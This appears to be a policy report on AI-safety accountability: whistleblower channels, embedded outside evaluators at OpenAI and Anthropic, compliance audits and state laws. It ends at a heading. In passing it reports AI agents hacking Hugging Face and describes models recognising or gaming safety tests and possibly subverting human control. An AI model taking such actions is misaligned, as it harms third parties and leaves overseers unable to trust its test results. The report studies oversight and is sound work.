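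People disagreed about the accord mostly over whether more would follow. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The task force may still recommend something firmer. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that it adopted its charter in mid-October, with 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI, and commissioned a report covering "model control and accountability", among other risks.

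None of the four commitments concerns employees who want to report a problem. The board committee hears from the teams that run the controls and from the auditors, so an engineer outside those teams has no route to it under the accord. If she finds a missing test, she would have to rely on her company's own reporting policy. Koch (2026) reports in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the signing for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, an allegation they dispute.

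### Who hears an employee's concern?

In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, concluded that OpenAI has published the most detailed policy of the leading developers. AIWI had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of an earlier version, so it was partly assessing changes it had asked for.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They may report anonymously through a hotline called the Integrity Line, and OpenAI promises that it can't use the hotline's metadata to identify them. They need only a reasonable belief, not proof. They may also go to a government agency without telling the company first, and OpenAI names the California attorney general as one official to whom they can report a catastrophic danger.

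OpenAI's next step depends on how it classifies the report. If the report alleges misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. Investigators gather documents and interview people, and the person who reported normally gets an update within 30 days. If the report is an "AI Safety Concern", the compliance team and in-house experts review whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says isn't a formal investigation.

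OpenAI lists intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety framework, as a safety concern. A skipped weapons test could be either. An engineer who finds the test marked as done, but no results, does not know whether anyone skipped it on purpose. If the compliance team treats her report as a safety concern, it may ask whether senior people were comfortable releasing the model and never establish who marked the test as done.

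OpenAI has a reasonable argument for the softer process. People who work on AI safety disagree all the time in good faith, and a company that investigated every disagreement as possible misconduct would soon discourage people from disagreeing. The argument works well for disputes about how much testing is enough, but whether a test took place is a question of fact that somebody should investigate. A separate track for safety concerns makes it easier to recast a breach as a difference of opinion, much as the complaint handlers in Edelman's research did with discrimination.

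Anthropic describes three channels in its *Voluntary Commitments*: an emergency system for harmful uses of its products, an internal forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. It has also published a policy for handling reports of such breaches. AIWI notes that this policy is written for employees and board members and doesn't cover other lawbreaking or misconduct, which Anthropic says it deals with in policies it had not published. Under the 2024 version of the scaling policy, reports went to the executive responsible for that policy, but could go to the board if they were about that executive.

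Anthropic's published policy would fit the skipped test very well, because the framework promised that test, but it would be a bad fit for a danger the framework didn't foresee. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern would include such a danger, because it covers any good-faith worry that the company's technology could cause harm.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had told outsiders much less when reviewers looked in 2025. Google's general code of conduct, which covers DeepMind, directs staff to a manager, human resources or an ethics helpline and forbids retaliation. Meta has a similar code. These codes are written for a wide range of misconduct, such as bribery and harassment, and don't specify who would examine a warning about a dangerous model. xAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private. *Indicator Survey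 Responses 01* (2025) records xAI's explanation that the policy applies only to its employees. California now requires large frontier developers to give staff an anonymous channel for reporting catastrophic risks, but a company can meet this requirement and still run the channel poorly.

In each public policy, the people who first examine a report work for the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangements because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company if the matter went to court. Putting the compliance team in charge reduces this conflict of interest but does not remove it, since compliance staff also answer to management. The company also enforces its own ban on retaliation, so an employee who thinks her manager punished her for a report has to persuade the company, unless a law lets her take the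 case elsewhere.

Employees' freedom to report to outsiders is mostly limited to reporting to government. OpenAI lists leaks to the media as misconduct, and it lists taking documents outside its computer systems as theft unless the law protects doing so. The engineer may tell the attorney general about the missing test, but whether she may take the checklist with her depends on whistleblower law.

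### What happened in older industries

There is a good case for voluntary rules. They are quick to set up. The six companies agreed dates about two months after signing the accord, and a law would probably have taken far longer. The companies' engineers also know which tests are informative, and they can change a test when they find that a model recognizes it as a test. Finally, people may be more candid when an admission doesn't lead to a fine, whereas a developer that expects punishment for every bad result has a reason not to look very hard for them.

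The chemical industry tried something similar after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. At the end of that decade, the main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies, and required its members to sign up. In its early years, the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members who did little.

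King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, worked. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register to which US plants must report their emissions, to follow roughly 3,600 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. The companies that joined already tended to pollute more than their peers. After the programme started, they improved more slowly than companies that had stayed out.

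Companies that choose to join differ from those that don't, so the members might have done even worse without the programme. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants between 1988 and 2001. It estimated that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent. King and Lenox's explanation is opportunism, since without sanctions a company can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the work to others. The association later made outside certification compulsory.

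The comparison with AI isn't exact, because six famous companies are easier to watch than a trade association with well over a hundred members, and each has more of its own reputation at stake. But the chemical companies had to publish their emissions, so anyone could check whether a member was improving. Frontier developers publish no comparable figure for risk. If reputation failed to discipline companies whose pollution was on a public register, it seems unlikely to stop a developer from skipping a test when outsiders wouldn't know.

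In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found more encouraging results under particular conditions. The Environmental Protection Agency had offered to reduce penalties for companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves. Short and Toffel studied US industrial plants subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to see which of those that made this commitment kept it.

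Plants were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitments without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. In a companion paper, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the same researchers found that companies that reported themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance. Self-regulation can therefore change what a company does, but Short and Toffel conclude that it can't replace ordinary enforcement.

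These findings support part of the argument about candour. Companies seem to take a promise more seriously when they make it freely, which counts in favour of the accord's friendly tone. But the plants that kept their promises had inspectors nearby, and the accord provides for none. The result for poor compliers also suggests that voluntary rules work worst at the companies that most need them.

At first sight, the evidence on internal hotlines is better still. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) matched more than a million anonymised reports from NAVEX, a hotline provider, with the later legal troubles of the US public companies that received them. Heavier hotline use was associated with less legal trouble, although many complaints might seem to be the mark of a bad company. A company whose hotline use was one standard deviation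 higher had about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements.

The study can't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Managers who treat people well may get more reports and fewer lawsuits because staff trust them. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that hotlines are only for show, and it gives a company a selfish reason to want more complaints.

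That reason is weaker for frontier safety. Ignoring a report of harassment or accounting fraud risks a lawsuit from an identifiable victim or a fine from an agency, so managers save money by dealing with it early. But a manager who ignores a report of a skipped weapons test may avoid the cost of delaying a release and face no later consequences. Internal channels at AI companies would probably work better if ignoring reports were expensive, but the companies can't easily arrange that among themselves.

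Developers could at least publish how many safety reports they receive, how many reach the board and how long they take to respond. Stubben and Welch's findings suggest that outsiders should worry more about a very low number of reports than about a high one. If a company has thousands of employees and a new model every few months, but its hotline receives few or no reports, people probably don't trust the hotline.

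## Can outside evaluators check what a developer says about its models?

If a developer published how many safety reports it receives, outsiders would have to trust the figures, just as they have to trust its test results. The alternative is to let independent evaluators inspect the company from inside. In the autumn of 2026, two frontier developers began to allow this. Six people from the evaluator METR now work in Anthropic's offices, and OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside organisations.

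A year earlier, evaluators mostly tested whatever a company chose to send them. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces parts of the company's contracts with evaluators from that period. The contracts required evaluators to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, and treated both the outputs of unreleased models and the contract terms as confidential. An evaluator that found something alarming in an unreleased model therefore needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public, and might not have been allowed to disclose that restriction.

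### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, autonomous AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In August, METR briefly investigated how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together.

Investigating an incident is in some ways easier than assessing a model. The victim is outside the company and wants to know what happened, and the developer can't plausibly deny the incident. But the developer usually holds the records of its agents' reasoning, so an investigator still needs its cooperation. An investigation also starts only after something has gone visibly wrong. It would do little good if a developer skipped a weapons test, because the first visible sign could be an attack.

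Evaluators also run AI agents, so METR had to check whether agents had hacked third parties during its own evaluations. METR (2026) reported at the end of August that an initial scan had found no evidence of this.

The incident increased pressure on developers to give evaluators access before anything went wrong. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised them ongoing access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of that promise. They object mainly to the limits on what evaluators may examine and whom they may talk to.

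### Who decides what evaluators examine?

An assessment starts with an agreement about its scope. At this stage, a company can keep an awkward subject out of the report without having to censor a finding.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's broad pledge in full. Under it, the evaluators would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Someone with that job could ask for the results of every test the company's safety framework requires.

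OpenAI has instead given each organisation a particular subject, as it explains in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check four claims: that training didn't encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't tried it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
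- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

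Apollo will check claims specific enough that it could find them false, which makes this a better scope than a general invitation to look around. Goodfire's role is much less like a check, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

All four subjects concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice misbehaviour. If OpenAI had been the company that skipped its biological weapons test, nobody would have asked any of the four organisations to look for the results.

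Anthropic might do better here, because it also works with SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biological risks. But according to *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited publication rights than it gives METR. SecureBio, the evaluator most likely to notice that a test for weapons risks is missing, may therefore be less free than METR to tell the public.

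### Access to models, records and staff

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives an unusually full account of the access an evaluator gets. From early December, Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), many transcripts from past training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe.

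Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. OpenAI also approves the individuals given access and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should make an unreasonable refusal embarrassing. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Conversations with staff are harder to arrange. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She said that employees "help you find your blind spots". Their help is especially useful when a record is missing, because an evaluator may not notice its absence even after reading a thousand other documents.

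Apollo may talk freely only to OpenAI employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If the engineer who couldn't find the test results worked at OpenAI and wasn't on the list, she couldn't ask Apollo for advice without OpenAI learning that she had tried. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but the company would still learn whom they want to hear from.

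Even if she were on the list, Apollo couldn't publish what she said without either a formal statement from OpenAI confirming it or independent evidence of its own. The rule is understandable, because employees can be mistaken and a published rumour could do a lot of damage. But when no document supports an employee's account, the rule lets the company decide whether Apollo can use it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, though readers might not learn what OpenAI declined to confirm.

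Companies have reason to worry about leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that they feared evaluators might take secrets to a rival. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators, and preventing evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Attackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it considered both incidents near misses.

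Having a company employee watch the evaluators would protect trade secrets but would also make it harder for anyone to tell them something the company doesn't want them to know.

### Testing a model and judging an argument

Evaluators with access can run their own tests or examine the company's. Running their own gives more independent evidence, but it isn't always practical. In 2025, OpenAI tested whether someone could retrain gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, to make it dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Few organisations outside the major developers could repeat such large experiments, so OpenAI asked evaluators to criticise its methods instead. It adopted some of their suggestions and published its reasons for rejecting others. The evaluators improved the experiments but still had to rely on OpenAI's results.

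Outside evaluators can find flaws in the evidence a developer presents. In a review published in May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

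METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because other evidence had since appeared, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. Readers therefore learned that Anthropic's argument was poor, even though METR accepted the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

Establishing that a model is safe is much harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" and "verifying" when the risk is that people lose control of AI. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests. Companies also rarely make standardised claims that an outsider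 could confirm or refute.

Cotra's objection is strong for questions about what a future model might do, but much weaker for questions about what a company has done, such as whether Anthropic miscounted a survey answer or whether anyone ran the weapons test. Evaluators need the records to answer these factual questions, but they don't need a mature science of AI risk.

### Who controls the published report?

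The company usually reads an evaluator's draft before publication. It can correct mistakes and remove information that would help attackers, but it can also remove findings that would embarrass it.

Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication in private negotiations. The agreements vary, but they are considerably better than the older contracts.

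| Arrangement | Can the company stop publication? | What can it remove? | What can readers learn about the limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contracts, as of 2025 | Yes, by withholding approval | Confidential information, including outputs of unreleased models | Possibly very little, because the contract terms are confidential |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | No | Non-public information | Whether Anthropic removed anything, and whether findings depended on it |
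| Apollo Research at OpenAI, 2026 | Not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | How removals and unconfirmed statements affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, 2026 | Yes, for results about internal-only models | Intellectual property and other non-public information | What OpenAI refused, and how that affected the conclusions |

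Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. This is new even for METR. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined another part of the company's August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under older terms that let Anthropic block publication or remove any part. They report that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions, but readers have to take their word for it. An evaluator who knows about a veto may also write more cautiously from the start.

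Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish any results about it. This restriction matters because the public knows less about that model than about released ones, which outsiders can already test to some extent.

Transluce will, however, give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee. This makes it harder for managers to hide a bad result, as long as the committee is willing to act on one.

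OpenAI can also request delays. Its principles for outside assessments include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Security researchers commonly accept such delays, because publishing a weakness before the company has fixed it helps attackers. That reason doesn't apply to a finding that a company broke a promise. Announcing that a test is missing helps attackers very little, and a delay might let the company sell the model for months before its customers find out.

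### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR has already put Anthropic's arrangement to a difficult test. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published in November, is about how much AI is speeding up the development of Anthropic's models. If AI does more and more of this work, models could improve faster than people can test or control them.

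According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

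METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It stressed that this estimate was uncertain and said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3.

The estimate relies partly on an index that combines scores from many tests into one number. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

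When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the difference. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would exaggerate the recent improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

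Outsiders can test released models and argue about whether 1.4 or 1.9 is the better figure. They can't check the internal data on computing power or staff, or hear the interviews, so nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's full analysis. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's programme that repeatable tests matter as well as access.

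Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

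Anthropic's explanation is plausible because the best evidence that a company has found a way to speed up its research may well show how it did so, and publishing that evidence could speed up everyone else. One of Reuters' sources had described the same overlap between valuable secrets and evidence about risk. But a company with something to hide would give the same explanation, and readers can't see what Anthropic removed. They have to trust METR, which saw the removed evidence and was free to say how much its conclusions depended on it.

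METR's access was most useful for comparing what Anthropic published with what it had written privately. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup factor just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the real figure exceeded two. Using numbers in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

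In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement wasn't exactly false, but it left out doubts that a reader would have wanted to know about. Testing the public product would not have revealed how Anthropic had described its own uncertainty in private.

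### Who chooses and pays the evaluator?

METR was willing to criticise Anthropic, but Anthropic chose METR and could choose a more agreeable evaluator next time. Financial auditors have long had this conflict of interest. Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000, Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, such as consulting. Andersen approved accounts that concealed large debts, and its staff destroyed Enron documents as an official investigation approached. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, and Andersen gave up auditing public companies the following year. The risk of losing its valuable reputation and many other clients had not been enough to make Andersen stand up to Enron.

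METR and Transluce try to avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by not taking payment for these assessments. OpenAI offers to pay evaluators but says that payment never depends on the result. Anthropic's criteria for independence exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company.

Gyges argues that METR is still too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time.

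Gyges wrote this in September, before METR reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence and might have crossed its warning threshold. Those reports are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR is merely protecting its friends. But the concern about access remains, because an evaluator that has built its reputation on seeing inside Anthropic would lose a great deal if Anthropic shut it out, even if Anthropic paid it nothing.

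*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when the audited company no longer chooses or pays its auditor. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor to measure their pollution and report the results to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years.

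Under the new rules, each plant received a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59 percent actually did. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

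This is unusually good evidence, because random assignment makes it unlikely that the plants under the new rules were cleaner or better run to begin with. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed. Paying auditors from a central fund might have achieved little if nobody had checked their work. The plants also had a regulator that could punish them for what an honest report revealed.

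Frontier developers could copy part of this by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. Only a few organisations are qualified, so random assignment would often mean choosing between two or three of them. Checking the evaluators' work would be much harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could measure a chimney's emissions again. No instrument measures how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe. Someone could at least check the factual parts of an evaluator's report, such as whether the results of a required test exist. Evaluators who expected that check would have a good reason to look for the results themselves.

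### Checking a company against its own promises

An evaluator who looks for the missing results is doing something close to an auditor's job. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this routine. An outside reviewer would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. But the narrow scope makes the job manageable while the science is immature, and it largely avoids Cotra's objection.

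Homewood and colleagues suggest turning the framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. A promise to test for biological risks before every release would become a requirement to produce the results, with a date and the exact version of the model. They describe three levels of ambition:

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A large accounting firm | An accounting firm and an evaluator | An accounting firm and subject experts |
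| Evidence | Public documents, organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also technical systems and code |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |
| If the company fails | Nothing has to wait | Some actions wait until it complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until it complies in key areas |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |

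The minimalist review would almost certainly miss the skipped weapons test, because the published document states that the company completed its testing. The review might even make matters worse, since the company could then advertise that an accounting firm had reviewed its safety framework. In the more ambitious version, the reviewer might see the release checklist, but the test is ticked off there. The reviewer would discover the omission only by asking for the results or if an employee mentioned that they were missing. A comprehensive review would have the best chance of catching it, because the reviewer could search the company's systems.

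A thorough review takes up the time of staff and lawyers, and it shows outsiders where the company's defences are weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They recommend precautions such as logging which files reviewers open, escorting them and appointing an employee to coordinate the review.

Homewood and colleagues also cite research suggesting that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they haven't raised with senior management. A reviewer has no launch date to meet and has come to hear about them. But Homewood and colleagues list self-censorship as a practical obstacle, and some of their own precautions could make it worse. If an escort sits in on the interview, the engineer might not want to mention the missing results. If the company logs the files a reviewer opens, it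 can probably work out who suggested looking at the checklist.

Staff also know that their manager will still be there after the reviewer leaves in a few weeks. After OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, a cautious employee there may decide to answer only what the reviewer asks. Private interviews that the reviewer arranges directly with staff would help. Interviewing everyone who worked on a release would also help, because the company then couldn't tell from the interview list who had raised the problem.

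## What changes when the law requires an audit?

AI developers can usually decline a compliance review. Illinois is the first US state to require yearly audits, which the largest frontier developers will have to undergo starting in January 2028. Members of Congress have proposed going further.

An audit law first requires a developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The developer must then hire an outside auditor to check its compliance, open its records to that auditor, and let the findings reach an official who can take the developer to court. The auditor still can't fine anyone, but a company that ends the audit early or refuses to hand over test results commits a violation separate from any breach of its framework.

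The company no longer decides whether or how often to have an audit, and it has much less say over what the auditor may see. But it often keeps a good deal of control. Under the Illinois law, it picks and pays the auditor, writes the framework that the auditor checks, and edits the report before anyone else reads it.

The table compares the main models. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, has two columns because it would require one kind of audit for large developers and an additional kind for very large ones.

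| | California (SB 53) | Illinois | Great American AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: ongoing assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor? | No audit required | Developer | Developer, among licensed firms | Developer | Developer, among licensed firms |
| Who licenses it? | – | Nobody | A federal AI centre | Nobody | A Commerce Department official |
| Who pays? | – | Developer | Developer | Developer, whatever the result | Developer |
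| What standard applies? | The company's own framework | The company's own framework and the act | The act, and whether safeguards are adequate | The company's own framework, which must meet federal minimums | Whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk |
| Who sees the report? | – | Public and state officials, after redaction | The federal centre, and state attorneys general who ask | Public and officials, after redaction | The Commerce official and the developer, at the same time |
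| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

### California's "trust but verify"

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the bill also set penalties of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation. For a model trained with $500 million of computing, the maximum would have been $50 million.

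SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, is much less demanding. Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to publish a framework and follow it. Developers must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about any critical safety incident within 15 days. Officials can follow up on what developers report, but the law doesn't require anyone to check the company's records first.

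This approach follows the "trust but verify" principle that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the state in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by thirteen authors for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, assesses the law a year after it passed. One author has since joined Anthropic and another California's Office of Emergency Services. The report treats SB 53 mainly as a way to gather evidence. Legislating too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and gives government bodies the power to check their claims.

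The Carnegie report calls the law "a critical first step" and says it should not be the last. It argues that California needs a stronger supply of outside assessment and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Those are large gaps in a scheme that depends on verification. An official who reads a company's published statement that it completed all its tests has no particular reason to ask for the results of any one of them.

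Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that without outside verification the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says in *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) that it is unclear whether even the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents met the threshold for an incident report. The public knows about most such incidents because companies chose to disclose them.

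Bauer-Kahan introduced the ASSURE Act on 7 December 2026 to strengthen SB 53. It would place state-assigned evaluators inside every developer that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier research. It would also cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours.

California has meanwhile started to regulate auditors. In September, Newsom signed laws that create a state registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private bodies that assess AI systems (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The governor's office calls these the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Developers can use the registry to find an auditor, but SB 53 still doesn't require them to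 hire one.

### What an Illinois auditor could find

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Most of it resembles SB 53 and takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the auditor must have technical expertise in frontier safety and must assess the company's compliance and internal controls.

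This is close to the more ambitious kind of compliance review that Homewood and colleagues proposed, and it has a fair chance of catching the skipped weapons test. The company promised the test in its framework, the law requires it to follow the framework, and the auditor can demand the results. But because the audit is yearly, the finding might come months after the release.

The auditor must say whether the company has "substantially" complied. According to Levi and colleagues, the report has to explain deviations only if the company has not. A lenient auditor could decide that a company had substantially complied if it ran 40 of its 41 promised tests, even if the missing test concerned biological weapons.

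Lawyers also disagree about how much the auditor has to check. Levi and colleagues say the audit covers all the company's duties under the act. DLA Piper, in *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), reads it as covering only the part of the act about frameworks. On that reading, the auditor might not have to check whether the company reported its incidents.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. It can remove whatever it thinks necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but should describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full report, though the company must keep a copy while it offers a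 frontier model and for five years afterwards.

That is awkward because only the attorney general can sue to enforce the act, and the attorney general gets a version edited by the company that might be sued. A court could presumably order the company to produce the rest, but the attorney general would first need a reason to go to court.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes the same core publishing duties but does not require an audit. Like Illinois's law, it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations. It defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, while the threshold in California and Illinois is 50.

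### The proposals in Congress

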